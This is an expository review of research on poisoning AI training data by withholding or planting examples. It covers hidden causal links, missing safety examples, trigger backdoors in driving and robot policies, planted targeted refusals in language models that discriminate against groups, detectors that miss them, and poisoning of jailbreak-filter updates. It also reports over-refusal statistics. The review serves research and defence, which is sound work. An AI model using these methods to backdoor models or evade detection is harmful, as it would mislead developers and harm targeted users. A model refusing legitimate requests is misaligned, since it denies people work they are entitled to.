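A sensor can digitally sign each record so that anyone can check later that it is unaltered. An attacker who handles signed data can't forge or edit it, but can still withhold some of it, and gaps are so common in real data that they may not arouse suspicion. *Deception by Omission* (Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of attack on software that infers cause and effect from data. The attacker's goal is to make the software miss one particular cause.

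Suppose that 40% of the patients in a study took a drug and recovered, 40% did neither, 10% took it without recovering and 10% recovered without it. The drug seems to work. If it had no effect, and half the patients still took it and half still recovered, each group would make up 25%. To hide the effect, the attacker divides this 25% by each group's real share, which gives 0.625 for the two large groups and 2.5 for the two small ones. Dividing both numbers by the larger, 2.5, gives the fraction of each group to keep, which is a quarter of the large groups and all of the small ones. The four groups are now the same size, so the drug appears to have no effect, although all the remaining records are genuine.

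Koyuncu and colleagues prove that this approach can deceive a learner that assumes the gaps have nothing to do with the hidden values. In the drug example, though, the attacker has to hide 60% of the patients. The researchers therefore also trained a neural network to choose which individual values to hide, using a simulation of the learner and a penalty for hiding too many.

In a test with three artificial variables, the network hid 27% of the values, and the targeted link disappeared in every run. This worked even against types of learner it wasn't designed for. Hiding the same amount at random never removed the link. On a real dataset with 853 samples and 11 variables, the network hid 14% of the values and removed the link in 70% to 100% of runs, depending on the learner. Random gaps removed it in 15% to 65% of runs for all but one learner. For that learner, the link was missing in every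 run with either kind of gap, so it may never have found the link in the first place.

The simpler method of keeping fixed fractions was less reliable. In a test with six variables, it failed almost every time against one family of learners, even though it hid 70% of the values in two columns. A follow-up by Koyuncu (2024), *Exploiting the Data Gap*, examined ordinary statistical models and found that hiding less than 20% of the data was enough to make significant factors look insignificant, including in a standard dataset on Californian house prices.

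These experiments were about causes, but prohibitions often depend on circumstances in a similar way. For example, a safe gap for merging onto a highway depends on the weather. A supplier could make the weather seem irrelevant by withholding certain drives, and the car might then accept fair-weather gaps in the rain. Signatures would not prevent this, because they show that each record is genuine but not that the collection is complete.

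### Losing knowledge or losing a rule

Researchers have hardly tested attacks that omit examples to change what a language model learns is forbidden. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, list withholding data among the ways to poison a model but call it less frequent. In their example, a participant in a project to improve a legal model withholds every document about one statute. The model then makes more mistakes about that statute or responds with "I don't know." They say withholding data usually makes a model less knowledgeable rather than causing it to behave wrongly.

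Leaving out documents that contain knowledge can make a model ignorant. A model that has never read about locks can't help a burglar. If the training data include plenty about locks but no refusals to help burglars, the model has the knowledge without the prohibition. If the data include those refusals but no examples of helping people who have locked themselves out, the model may learn a false prohibition and refuse to help those people too.

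The best evidence on missing prohibitions comes from experiments that left out safety examples for other reasons. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh ran one in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), a paper mainly about planting refusals. They used federated learning, in which several participants, called clients, each train a copy of a model on private data and send only the resulting changes to a central server, which averages them. Ten clients each had 500 examples, of which 3% taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The finished model scored 95 on an automated measure of safety, compared with 38.5 when no client had such examples.

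A difference of 56.5 points thus came from about 150 examples out of 5,000. The helpfulness scores were almost the same, at 4.23 and 4.24, so a developer who measured only helpfulness would not have noticed the difference. Prohibitions are easy to leave out because so little of the training data teaches them.

Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, removed safety examples more selectively. They studied models that can answer a question about a picture either in words or by marking a spot on it, which a robot might then act on. One harmful request was to find a place in a room where somebody could inject drugs without the staff noticing. Before any extra training, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78% of harmful requests when it had to answer in words but only 9.7% when it had to mark a spot. After training on refusals of both kinds, it refused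 92.9% when answering in words and 96.5% when marking a spot.

The researchers then repeated the training without the safety examples that involved marking a spot. The model still refused 86.5% of the harmful requests in words, but only 1.8% of those that asked it to mark a spot, a lower share than before the training. A tester who tried only questions in words would have thought the model fairly safe.

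They also tried leaving out the safety examples in words, both the refusals and the helpful answers to harmless questions. In a separate test, the model then refused 55% of harmless questions, compared with 24.7% after the full training. The missing helpful answers are the most likely cause, since removing refusals should not make a model refuse more. Similarly, Xue and colleagues found that over-refusal depends heavily on which harmless examples a developer includes.

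### When other data fill the gap

Al Mamun and colleagues tested what happens when every client lacks refusal examples, so their experiment does not show what a single client could do by withholding them. One client in ten would remove only about 15 of the 150 examples, and the other nine would still teach the model to refuse.

In another of their experiments, two of the ten clients replaced all their data, including their ordinary safety examples, with material that taught the model to refuse a harmless topic. The model still scored 92.5 for safety, or 90 when those clients also tampered with the training process, so the other eight clients' examples were apparently enough. But the planted refusals may also have helped the model keep refusing, so two clients who only withheld their safety examples might do more damage. If one company supplied all the safety examples, it could cause the whole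 drop to 38.5 by leaving them out.

How well other data fill a gap also depends on how far their lessons carry over to the missing cases. The training data of Shayegani and colleagues contained nothing from their robot-safety test, which includes questions such as which object would roll off a conveyor belt and injure somebody. Training still raised the model's refusal rate on that test from 4.9% to 68.9% when it had to mark a spot. Examples of refusals on other subjects had filled much of the gap, but examples of refusing in words had not helped the model refuse requests to mark a spot. A saboteur would therefore do better to withhold a type of example with no close substitute than one subject among many.

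Facts are harder to withhold because people repeat them. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of leaving out websites whose owners ask AI companies not to collect their pages. Leaving out all such sites removed 8% of the training text but made no real difference to a small model's general knowledge. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well lowered the average score only from 42.8 to 42.6. Other sites had republished many of the articles or reported the same facts.

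By contrast, when Fan and colleagues put the withheld medical pages back in the later part of training, the score rose from 61.4 to 63.0 on a medical test and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a test of health and science facts. The gains are small and come from one size of model, but they suggest that fewer other sites carried the medical information. Models that had not trained on New York Times articles also knew slightly less about the details of those articles.

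When a learner infers rules from behaviour, other people's data can more easily correct a false belief that a bridge is closed than reveal a real closure that a saboteur has hidden. Unless the learner expects some rule-breaking, one honest drive across an open bridge disproves the false closure, so a saboteur would have to control nearly every recording from people who use the bridge. The learner will quickly discover a hidden closure only if people who would normally have crossed the bridge also contribute drives. Having many varied contributors therefore offers no protection if only one of them supplies the relevant examples, as when a mining company's lorries are the only vehicles on its site's roads, or one translation firm writes all the refusal examples in a language.

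### Choosing which examples to keep

A supplier who can choose from a large collection can also influence a model in ways unrelated to the subject of the examples. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), using existing collections of preference comparisons. They gave a model an instruction, such as to reply in Spanish, and measured how much more probable the instruction made each answer. They kept the comparisons in which it most strongly favoured the better answer over the worse one. Each comparison favours the instructed behaviour only very slightly, but the effect adds up over thousands of them. A second model trained on the selection replied in Spanish, although the original collection contained no Spanish.

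Other researchers have had mixed results with this method. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how 25,000 comparisons, selected from 740,000, made models more sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with or flatter the user. A different selection made them more misaligned, and a random one had less effect in both cases. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reproduced the effect on sycophancy with the same collection. In another collection, 25,000 selected comparisons had no more effect than a random set.

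Reading the selected examples may not help much in predicting what a model will learn from them. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched for ordinary-looking datasets that cause unexpected behaviour, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. One of their four methods was to select examples from existing data. They asked machine learning researchers to predict a side effect of each of 64 datasets. The researchers were right 63% of the time and a leading language model 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

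It is less clear that selection alone could remove a prohibition. Ye and colleagues found that the methods based on hidden traits, which include selection, worked better for simple preferences than for more open-ended behaviour. Selection also wastes data. Keeping 25,000 of 740,000 comparisons means discarding about 97% of them, which is practical only for someone who controls the whole collection and whose customer does not know how large it was.

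## How do robots and other imitators cope with bad demonstrations?

Leaving examples out requires control over a collection of demonstrations, but anyone who contributes can add bad ones. Many get in by accident, as when drivers ignore road closures or people steering robot arms by remote control drop things. The damage depends on whether the learner uses a bad demonstration as evidence about a rule, as a constraint learner does, or copies it, as a behaviour-cloning learner does.

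### Constraint learners and broken rules

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a set of standard tests for constraint learners. Five of the tests use simulated robots, each with an area it must not enter. One robot, the half-cheetah, earns reward for the distance it runs and can run backwards more easily than forwards, so its rule limits how far back it may go. The researchers trained expert robots with access to the rules and recorded their runs. They could then measure how often a learner trained only on the recordings broke those rules.

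They compared four methods. The first trains a classifier to distinguish the experts' behaviour from the learner's, and the second turns a similar judgement into a penalty on the reward. The third, MECL, is Anwar and colleagues' neural-network method, which builds on Scobee and Sastry's formula. The fourth estimates a range of plausible rules instead of a single best one.

None of the four methods was reliable, even with clean demonstrations. Two never broke the half-cheetah's limit, but the other two did, the classifier in 47% of test runs and MECL in 40%. In two highway-driving tests, one with a speed limit and one with a minimum gap between cars, the four methods broke the rule in 14% to 41% of runs.

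The researchers then made the expert robots take some random actions, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the recorded runs contained a violation. The learners broke the rules more often as this share rose, and the classifier and the penalty method were affected most. MECL's results changed least and got much worse only at 80%, but its results on the half-cheetah were poor to begin with.

In Scobee and Sastry's original method, a single crossing by an expert rules out a hard prohibition. MECL can still infer a rule when half the experts' runs break it, partly because it gives each action a graded score. If the experts briefly enter an area and the learner spends most of its time there, training still pushes the score towards "forbidden". A run also counts as a violation even if only one of its steps breaks the rule, so the share of forbidden steps may have been far below 80%.

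The violations in this test were random, whereas a saboteur would choose where to put them. Suppose a city has ten closed bridges, each like the one on the bridge map, and a learner has 100 recorded drives for each. Thirty of the 1,000 drives (3%) ignore a closure. If those thirty are spread evenly, each bridge has three crossings and 97 avoidances, and a learner that expects 5% of drivers to break rules will correctly infer all ten closures. If a saboteur sends all thirty over the same bridge, 30% of that bridge's drives cross it, which is just enough for the drives to count as evidence against the closure.

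Random actions are also unlikely to plant a false prohibition, because they take the experts to more places. In a separate test, moderate random noise in the robots' movements made two of the methods, including MECL, break the rules less often because they inferred stricter ones. The benchmark did not include experts that deliberately avoided something allowed.

Some newer methods depend even more on honest demonstrators. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* assumes that every demonstration obeys the rule. Like Chou and colleagues, it generates routes more rewarding than the demonstrated ones, but it marks as forbidden only the places on them that are further than a set distance from every demonstrated route. A single demonstration that cut through a forbidden area would therefore stop the method from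 marking anything within that distance of its path as forbidden.

The method also marked many allowed places as forbidden when the demonstrations were honest. In a test where a robot arm had to avoid tall cylinders, the method found 94% of the forbidden space, but more than half of the space it marked as forbidden was allowed. The same paper criticises MECL for sometimes marking places as forbidden even though the demonstrators had visited them. This is an error when the demonstrators are honest, but it may also be why MECL can tolerate demonstrators who break the rules.

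### Copying without rules

A behaviour-cloning learner copies actions without inferring rules about what is forbidden, so bad demonstrations can't overturn a rule. If a fifth of the drivers at a junction turn onto a closed bridge, the learner will give that turn a probability of about a fifth. Bad demonstrations therefore tend to change its behaviour in proportion to their number, although one wrong action by the learner can still lead to others.

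An attacker can do more with a few examples by linking an action to a trigger. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, tested this in a car-racing video game. The learner saw small colour images of the track and chose between accelerating, braking, steering left, steering right and doing nothing. The researchers added a red square, three pixels wide, to one corner of images in which the demonstrator had accelerated, and left the recorded actions unchanged.

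Marking 5% of the acceleration images with a square, or 2.31% of all the data, was enough to make the poisoned learner accelerate in about 96% of the images that contained the square. A learner trained on clean data did so in about 31%. Without the square, the two drove almost equally well, with average scores of 839 and 841. A less visible patch of random noise made the learner accelerate in about 80% of images, and an ordinary driving test would not have revealed the effect of either patch.

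The timing of the trigger mattered more than its presence. The researchers allowed themselves to show it 100 times per drive. Shown at random moments, the red square lowered the average score only from 833 to 795, since accelerating on a straight road does little harm. They then showed it only when the learner strongly favored an action other than accelerating, as on a sharp bend. The average fell to −4,732, though scores varied widely between drives. With the noise patch, the same timing lowered the score from 858 to 577.

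In effect, the car had learned not to accelerate into a sharp bend, and the trigger switched that prohibition off. But the attacker also had to alter the car's camera images during the drive and see the confidence it assigned to each action, which someone who only supplies demonstrations normally couldn't do. The experiment covers only one game.

### Robots trained on pooled demonstrations

Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Developers often train these models on demonstrations from many laboratories and hobbyists. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) report that one community collection on LeRobot, an open platform for robot learning, contained about 22,900 recorded episodes from 481 datasets. They tested how few bad episodes it takes to disable a real robot.

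In one experiment, a robot arm had to pick up a Lego brick and put it on a black square. The researchers trained a small model on 320 good episodes that they had recorded themselves, plus one or three poisoned episodes. In the poisoned episodes, they added a made-up trigger word to the instruction and replaced the recorded movements with a single fixed arm position.

| Poisoned episodes added to 320 good ones | Success without the trigger word | Success with the trigger word |
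|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned episodes, less than 1% of the total, the robot failed in all 90 attempts with the trigger word and moved to the fixed position instead. The effect resembles a false prohibition that applies only when somebody says the word. The first row shows that the strange word alone lowered the clean model's success rate from 50% to 27.8%, so poisoning explains only the further fall to zero. The test involved one robot, one task and one word. Bühler and Schutera calculate that 1% of the community collection would be about 230 episodes, but leave open whether the attack would work at that scale.

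Making a robot do a different task seems harder than making it stop. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated robots pick up the wrong object, such as a cup instead of a bowl, whenever a certain object was in view. They tested four models with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. Two earlier attack methods succeeded in only 8% to 18% of attempts, depending on the model, while the researchers' own method succeeded in 78% on average.

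However, the new method also changes how the model is trained. It keeps the updates from clean and poisoned demonstrations separate until the end, then merges them, so that the many clean ones don't outweigh the few poisoned ones. This is possible for a company that fine-tunes models for others, but not for someone who only contributes demonstrations, so the earlier methods' results are a better guide to what a contributor could achieve with 1% of the data. Those methods worked better at higher poisoning rates, but often worsened the robot's normal performance, which would make the attack easier to notice.

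A customer could also watch the demonstrations. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) argue that openly dangerous demonstrations are trivial to detect by watching, so they study a supplier whose recordings all look safe. The supplier makes tiny changes to the video images. These changes have little effect on a robot trained directly on the recordings, but many developers now use a world model, an AI system that predicts how a scene will develop, to generate extra training data from such recordings. The changes cause the world model to generate dangerous demonstrations that the supplier never submitted.

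The researchers used this approach to plant a trigger in a simulated robot's policy, and they gave more preliminary evidence that it works on vision-language-action models. The attacker needs access to the inner workings of the world model, which is realistic if the developer uses a public one. World models were easier to manipulate when the scene was unfamiliar or the developer's instruction was vague. The supplier chooses the scenes, so it can pick unfamiliar ones. Inspection would be no better at catching a driver who takes the ring road to plant a false prohibition, because nothing about the drive looks dangerous.

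### Learning from the majority

Researchers have developed several ways to make imitation learning less sensitive to bad demonstrations. One uses medians, because a few extreme values barely change them. Suppose nine drivers take a bend at 30, 31, 29, 30, 32, 28, 31, 29 and 150 km/h. The last recording raises the average to about 43 km/h. If the learner instead splits the recordings, in order, into three groups of three, the group averages are 30, 30 and 70 km/h, and the median of those averages is 30 km/h.

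*Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to the learner's errors. The method trains two policies against each other. Each round, it randomly divides the recorded actions into small batches and calculates how much better one policy predicts each batch than the other. It then updates both policies using only the batch with the median difference. If 10% of the recorded actions are bad, each batch may contain at most three actions. Each bad action can spoil only one batch, so at least 70% of the batches are clean.

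The method's mathematical guarantee is for any share of bad data below half, even if an adversary chooses the bad data. But a batch can contain at most 1/(3ε) actions, where ε is the share of bad data. Since a batch needs at least one action, this limit can be met only if no more than a third of the data is bad.

In tests on four simulated robots, the researchers replaced up to 20% of the recorded actions with extreme or random ones. Ordinary behaviour cloning failed badly, and collecting more data did not help. The median method performed almost as well as a learner trained on clean demonstrations. The researchers picked the actions to replace at random, so these tests, like the constraint benchmark, do not show how well the method works when someone picks them deliberately.

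An honest majority in the whole collection may also fail to protect a particular rule. Suppose 50 of 100,000 recorded actions show drivers approaching a closed bridge, and a saboteur controls 40 of them. Those 40 are only 0.04% of the data but 80% of the evidence about the bridge. The guarantee limits the learner's average error across all the situations an expert meets, and always being wrong at one bridge would hardly change that average.

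Another approach gives each demonstration a weight. In *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021), the user first states how many demonstrations can be trusted. The algorithm then divides that much weight among the demonstrations so that the learned behaviour is as predictable as possible. Demonstrations that agree with each other make the behaviour more predictable, so the algorithm keeps those and gives the others little or no weight.

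On a small grid map, the algorithm gave zero weight to one deliberately wrong route alongside two correct ones. It also ignored three random routes alongside two correct ones, so random demonstrations can be in the majority without misleading it. Deliberately wrong demonstrations do mislead it when they are in the majority, because they agree with each other. In two simulated control tasks, the researchers created wrong demonstrations by replacing the expert's actions with opposite ones. The algorithm kept its performance while correct demonstrations were in the majority, but did little better than choosing at random once the wrong ones outnumbered them.

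This approach could also miss a real rule even if nobody sabotages the data. If most of the recordings were made before a bridge closed, the few recent drivers who go around it disagree with the rest. The algorithm could give them no weight and discard the only evidence of the closure.

### Keeping the good parts

A demonstration may be wrong only in places, and discarding all of it wastes the good parts. *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) splits each demonstration into two or three parts and compares each part with demonstrations that are guaranteed to be clean. A classifier accepts or rejects the part based on how many actions the two share in the same situations and how far apart their paths lie. A good but unusual demonstration could fail this comparison, so the method also accepts a rejected part if it earns nearly as much reward as a clean one. The learner then trains a separate policy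 for each part of the task and joins the policies.

Dasgupta tested this on a moon-landing game, altering 30%, 60% or 90% of 1,000 demonstrations. At 30%, ordinary imitation still worked well. In one test at 90%, where the later part of each altered demonstration was changed, the typical score was −49 without the method and 262 with it, close to the score from clean demonstrations. The method can therefore work even when most demonstrations have been altered, as long as it has the clean set and a known reward.

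The clean set may account for most of the method's success. In the tests that split demonstrations in two and altered 60% or 90% of them, the method rejected both halves in 12 of 18 cases. The final score was 268.76 in all 12, presumably because the learner used only the clean demonstrations. The repair itself helped in the other six cases, where the method could keep at least one half.

The reward check is also a poor safeguard for prohibitions. It works in the landing game because bad flying loses points. But obeying a rule often lowers the reward, so a check based on travel time would accept a demonstration that saves time by crossing a closed bridge.

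### An attack that nobody seems to have tested

None of these experiments test a constraint learner against somebody who chooses demonstrations to mislead it, which is the attack that matters most for constraint inference. A limited search found no published experiment that does. The benchmark by Liu, Luo and colleagues tests constraint learners with random violations, and the studies with deliberate attackers use learners that copy actions. The calculations on the bridge map suggest that a few well-chosen drives could mislead a constraint learner, but they assume a very simple one.

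The benchmark is public, so researchers could run the missing experiment with fairly small changes. They could keep the overall rate of violations the same but concentrate them at one point on the boundary of the forbidden area instead of scattering them, then compare the results. To test for false prohibitions, they could add experts that obey every rule but always avoid one allowed place, and count how many of these runs it takes before each method marks that place as forbidden.

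## Can a language model be taught to refuse harmless requests?

Several research teams have planted false prohibitions in language models and measured the results, though nobody seems to have tried to plant one in a constraint learner. Ordinary safety training can also create false prohibitions by accident, and how this happens helps explain why a saboteur may need only a few examples.

### How refusals spread by accident

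Training links both the harmful and the harmless parts of a forbidden request to refusal. Xue and colleagues call the harmless parts refusal triggers. In a request for help with a fake testimonial video, the triggers include asking for help and mentioning a video, so a model that has learned to refuse this request may also refuse to help with an honest product video.

To test how far this spreads, the researchers took the harmless remainder of each harmful request and reworded it in stages until little of it was left. The filing-cabinet question became a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office. One model refused 2% of these final versions before refusal training and 96% after training on refusals alone. When ordinary helpful answers made up four fifths of the training weight, it still refused 45% of them, compared with 71% of the unreworded remainders. Refusal training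 therefore affects requests worded very differently from the training examples, though the effect weakens as the wording diverges.

The same pattern appears in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The harmless requests that a model refused had activations closer to those of the refusal triggers than the requests it answered did.

Shared cues probably don't fully explain why refusals spread. After training, one model refused most school arithmetic problems, which have little in common with burglary or fraud. Another model refused only 30% of them after the same kind of training, so how far refusals spread also depends on the model.

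The closely matched harmless examples that limit over-refusal also make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. With the closest examples in the training mix, a model refused 21% of a set of ordinary user requests and complied with 8% of a set of harmful ones. With looser examples, it refused 55% to 60% of the ordinary requests and complied with 3% to 4% of the harmful ones.

Widely used models have made the same kind of mistake. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet three models from 2024 refused 12% of them. The models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system harder to attack,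 but none of the requests to analyse logs.

The models refused 21.8% of the requests that said the work was authorised and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers reworded the first group to remove the authorisation, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the statement itself seems to have caused some of the refusals. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate such statements with people who falsely claim permission, which would make them more likely to refuse people who mention it honestly.

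A list of suspicious words predicted the refusals only slightly better than guessing, while a numerical representation of each request's overall meaning predicted them well. This agrees with the evidence from activations that a model tends to refuse requests close in meaning to those it learned to refuse. A saboteur can exploit this, because a few planted refusals may also make the model refuse many requests that are not in the training data.

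### Planting refusals on purpose

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes an early attempt to cause over-refusal deliberately. The researchers took a training set of 52,000 requests and answers and replaced between 1% and 10% of the answers with refusals that gave plausible reasons. They tested three models, the largest of which had 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was small by today's standards.

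The trained models produced new refusals for questions outside the training data. When the researchers asked which US state is the largest, one poisoned model replied that it had no access to real-time information. When they asked how to fix an air conditioner, a poisoned model replied that it had no access to the user's air conditioner. A model trained on clean data answered both questions properly.

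Refusals that gave varied, specific reasons made the damage harder to notice. With such refusals in 10% of the data, the largest model scored 0.80 for how closely its answers resembled a set of good ones, compared with 0.81 without poisoning. When every poisoned example contained the same stock apology instead, the score fell to 0.59.

However, these refusals could occur on any subject, so anyone who asked the model a few simple questions might soon have noticed that something was wrong. A saboteur who wants the fault to last would do better to limit it to a subject that few people ask about.

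### Refusing one group or subject

Al Mamun and colleagues planted refusals of this narrower kind. Their main training sets each contained 10,000 examples, of which 8,500 were ordinary instructions with helpful answers, 300 taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and 1,200 taught it to refuse harmless requests involving a chosen target. Two of the targets were subjects, men and the US Democratic Party. The other two were kinds of user, gamers and lawyers, whom the model had to recognise from how they asked their questions.

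For the subjects, the attacker also planted helpful answers to the same questions about other groups, which taught the model that the group was forbidden rather than the question. Xue and colleagues use much the same technique to reduce over-refusal, but here it limits over-refusal to the attacker's target.

Four models trained with all 1,200 planted examples refused 88% to 91% of the targeted requests, averaged over the four targets, and about 2% of requests on other subjects. They scored about as well as unpoisoned models on helpfulness and safety. The researchers then planted fewer examples. The table shows the results for Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters.

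| Target | Poisoning rate | Planted examples | Targeted requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four targets | 12% | 1,200 | 90.5% |
| Average of the four targets | 2% | 200 | 68% |
| Democratic Party, health policy only | 0.2% | 20 | 73% |

A newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, gave similar results, refusing 72% at a 2% poisoning rate and 76% at 0.2% with the narrower target.

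The narrower target needed only a tenth as many examples as the political party because people ask about a party in many ways. A model that has learned to refuse questions about the party's health policy will still answer questions about its history or its candidates, so blocking the whole subject requires an attacker to plant refusals for each of these contexts. The helpful answers about other groups also count towards the poisoning rate, which raises it further for broad targets.

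Twenty examples may not be enough in ordinary training, though. Al Mamun and colleagues went through their training data 100 times in the main experiments, while the 2023 study went through its data three times. More repetition gives each planted example more chances to affect the model. The models tested are also small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and most date from 2023. Nobody has shown that the same numbers hold for the much larger models that leading companies now sell.

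Some of the planted refusals survived later training. The researchers trained a poisoned model further on 1,000 examples about cricket, to imitate a customer adapting a model to a new purpose. After 150 passes through those examples, the model still refused 26% of requests about the Democratic Party, 27% of those about men, 20% of those from lawyers and 19% of those from gamers. The cricket training removed most of the planted refusals, although it wasn't designed to. Training aimed at them might remove more if the developer knew what they were.

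### From refusals to discrimination

Al Mamun and colleagues also built complete applications on poisoned models. One was a version of ChatDoctor, an open medical chatbot that asks patients for details such as age and ethnicity before it gives advice. The researchers first planted refusals aimed at South Asian patients, then trained the model on 10,000 real exchanges between patients and doctors. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the chatbot refused 23% of medical questions from patients who gave their ethnicity as South Asian, but rarely refused the same questions from other patients.

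The fault also carried over to nine other kinds of chat service, in areas such as business, education and careers. At the same 1% poisoning rate, the model refused up to 40% of requests from the targeted group and less than 10% of those from others.

The researchers also built a tool that summarises a résumé and then decides whether the candidate suits the job. They planted examples in which the model declined to summarise the résumés of Stanford University graduates. A refusal, which the candidate would never see, contains none of their qualifications, so the second step gives it a low score. At a 1% poisoning rate, the tool rejected 27% of 100 suitable Stanford graduates. It rejected only 2% when the researchers replaced Stanford with another university and changed nothing else in the résumés.

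Complaints are less likely to expose a false prohibition when a model's refusal goes to another program instead of a person. A patient whom a chatbot refuses has some reason to suspect a poisoned model, but a rejected job applicant has none, and the employer sees only a list of recommended candidates.

### Why the detectors missed it

Al Mamun and colleagues tested two existing detectors that look for signs of poisoning in a model's activations while it processes a request. One measures how strongly the model's units respond, and the other counts how many respond above a threshold. Both caught 98% to 100% of the requests that set off other kinds of poisoning, such as a trigger phrase that makes a model give harmful answers, but only 5% to 13% of the requests that set off planted refusals. Raising the poisoning rate from 2% to 10% improved detection by only three or four percentage points.

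The comparison was not entirely even, because the researchers trained the detectors partly on refusals of questions about men and tested them on a model that refused questions about the Democratic Party. One of the other attacks used the same trigger word in training and testing, which made it easy to catch. But the detectors also caught an attack with a trigger phrase that was not in their training data, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the difference. The paper's explanation is that a detector built without knowledge of the target can't distinguish a planted refusal from a proper one. Safe models refuse many requests, and their activations look much the same each time they refuse.

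Another tool, PEFTGuard, examines adapters, which are small add-on files that change how a model behaves without altering the model itself. The researchers trained PEFTGuard on adapters with planted refusals, then tested it on ten more with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 12%. It classified all ten as harmless, although it correctly identified adapters with other kinds of poisoning.

A developer who has the training data can also try to remove the poisoned examples before training finishes. One proposed method discards the examples that are hardest for a model to learn, on the theory that models learn ordinary examples faster than poisoned ones. In a test with 1% poisoned data, discarding the hardest half of all the examples removed 48% of the poisoned ones, compared with the roughly 50% expected from discarding half the data at random.

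Defences in federated training, where a server averages the changes from several clients, did little better. With one malicious client among ten, the shared model refused 59% of targeted requests. With two, it refused 95% of requests about the Democratic Party and 13% of those on other subjects. The researchers then tried four methods that either reject clients whose changes differ from the rest or reduce those clients' influence, but the model still refused between 91% and 94% of targeted requests.

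### Why refusal is easy to add

Al Mamun and colleagues argue that these methods fail because a model that can already refuse needs to change very little to refuse harmless requests too. Once it begins an answer with an apology, the rest of the refusal follows in words it has used many times before. Training the same model to give a new kind of answer, such as a false news story, requires changing what it writes from beginning to end.

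They express this with KL divergence, the measure that Scobee and Sastry used to compare predicted and observed routes. Here it measures how much a model's answers to a request have to change. Suppose the model now refuses the request with probability p and the attacker wants it to refuse with probability a. The smallest possible change is

a × ln(a/p) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − p))

If the model refuses a harmless request 1% of the time and the attacker wants it to refuse 90% of the time, the change is 3.8. If the attacker instead wants a new kind of answer that the model gives only once in 10,000 times, raising that to 90% requires a change of 8.0, about twice as much. If the attacker also wants to alter the wording within that kind of answer, the change is even larger.

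This supports the argument as long as the model was at least as likely to refuse as to give the new answer. That is probably true of most models that have had safety training, since they have a ready-made refusal for almost any request. But if refusals were extremely rare and the desired answers were already common, refusal could need the larger change, even after allowing for the wording. Al Mamun and colleagues' claim that refusal needs the smaller change whenever the new answers require any change in wording therefore does not follow.

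An experiment supported the argument more directly. The researchers trained one copy of a model to refuse 100 requests and another to answer them in ways it would not normally choose. Learning to refuse required smaller changes to the model. In federated training, malicious clients' models even stayed closer to the existing shared model than honest clients' models did, so a defence that looks for outliers would be more likely to reject an honest client than a malicious one.

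The same reasoning explains why discarding the hardest examples did not work. A planted refusal is an easy example for a model that has already learned to refuse.

### Poisoning a safety filter

A chatbot's safety filter may also block harmless requests. Developers have to keep updating these filters because people keep finding jailbreaks that get past them. In a method called Rapid Response, a developer collects new jailbreaks, has a language model write variations on each one, and retrains the filter to recognise them all as unsafe. After retraining on a few reported attacks, the filter can stop many similar ones. Anthropic uses this method in its safeguards.

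Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, asked whether an attacker could misuse the updates to make a filter block harmless requests. They built their own version of the process around Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter filter from Meta. Their attacker could submit jailbreaks but not alter the harmless training examples, the labels or the training itself.

Each update used 6,000 examples, half of them unsafe and half ordinary chatbot requests. A poisoning rate of 1% meant about 60 misleading examples. Each submission led to three or four training examples, so the attacker needed only 18 submissions. The true rate was often lower than 1% because some submissions didn't have the intended effect.

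The researchers first tried to make the filter block requests in a particular format. When they targeted multiple-choice questions, the poisoned filter marked every harmless one in the test as unsafe. The result was the same when they targeted each of three computer formats, including JSON, a common way of laying out data. For plain text, the figure was 91%. Without poisoning, the filter blocked almost none of these questions. The effect was usually confined to the targeted format, although the filter poisoned against multiple-choice questions also blocked 22% of the plain-text versions. Most of these rates barely changed on questions from a different collection, so the filter had learned to block the format rather than particular questions.

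Subjects were harder to isolate. At the same 1% poisoning rate, the filter blocked 98% of harmless questions about professional law, 96% about econometrics, 75% about international law, 73% about machine learning and 47% about high-school biology. On average, it blocked 4.7% of questions on subjects the attacker had not chosen. Econometrics was an exception, because poisoning aimed at it also affected related subjects such as machine learning.

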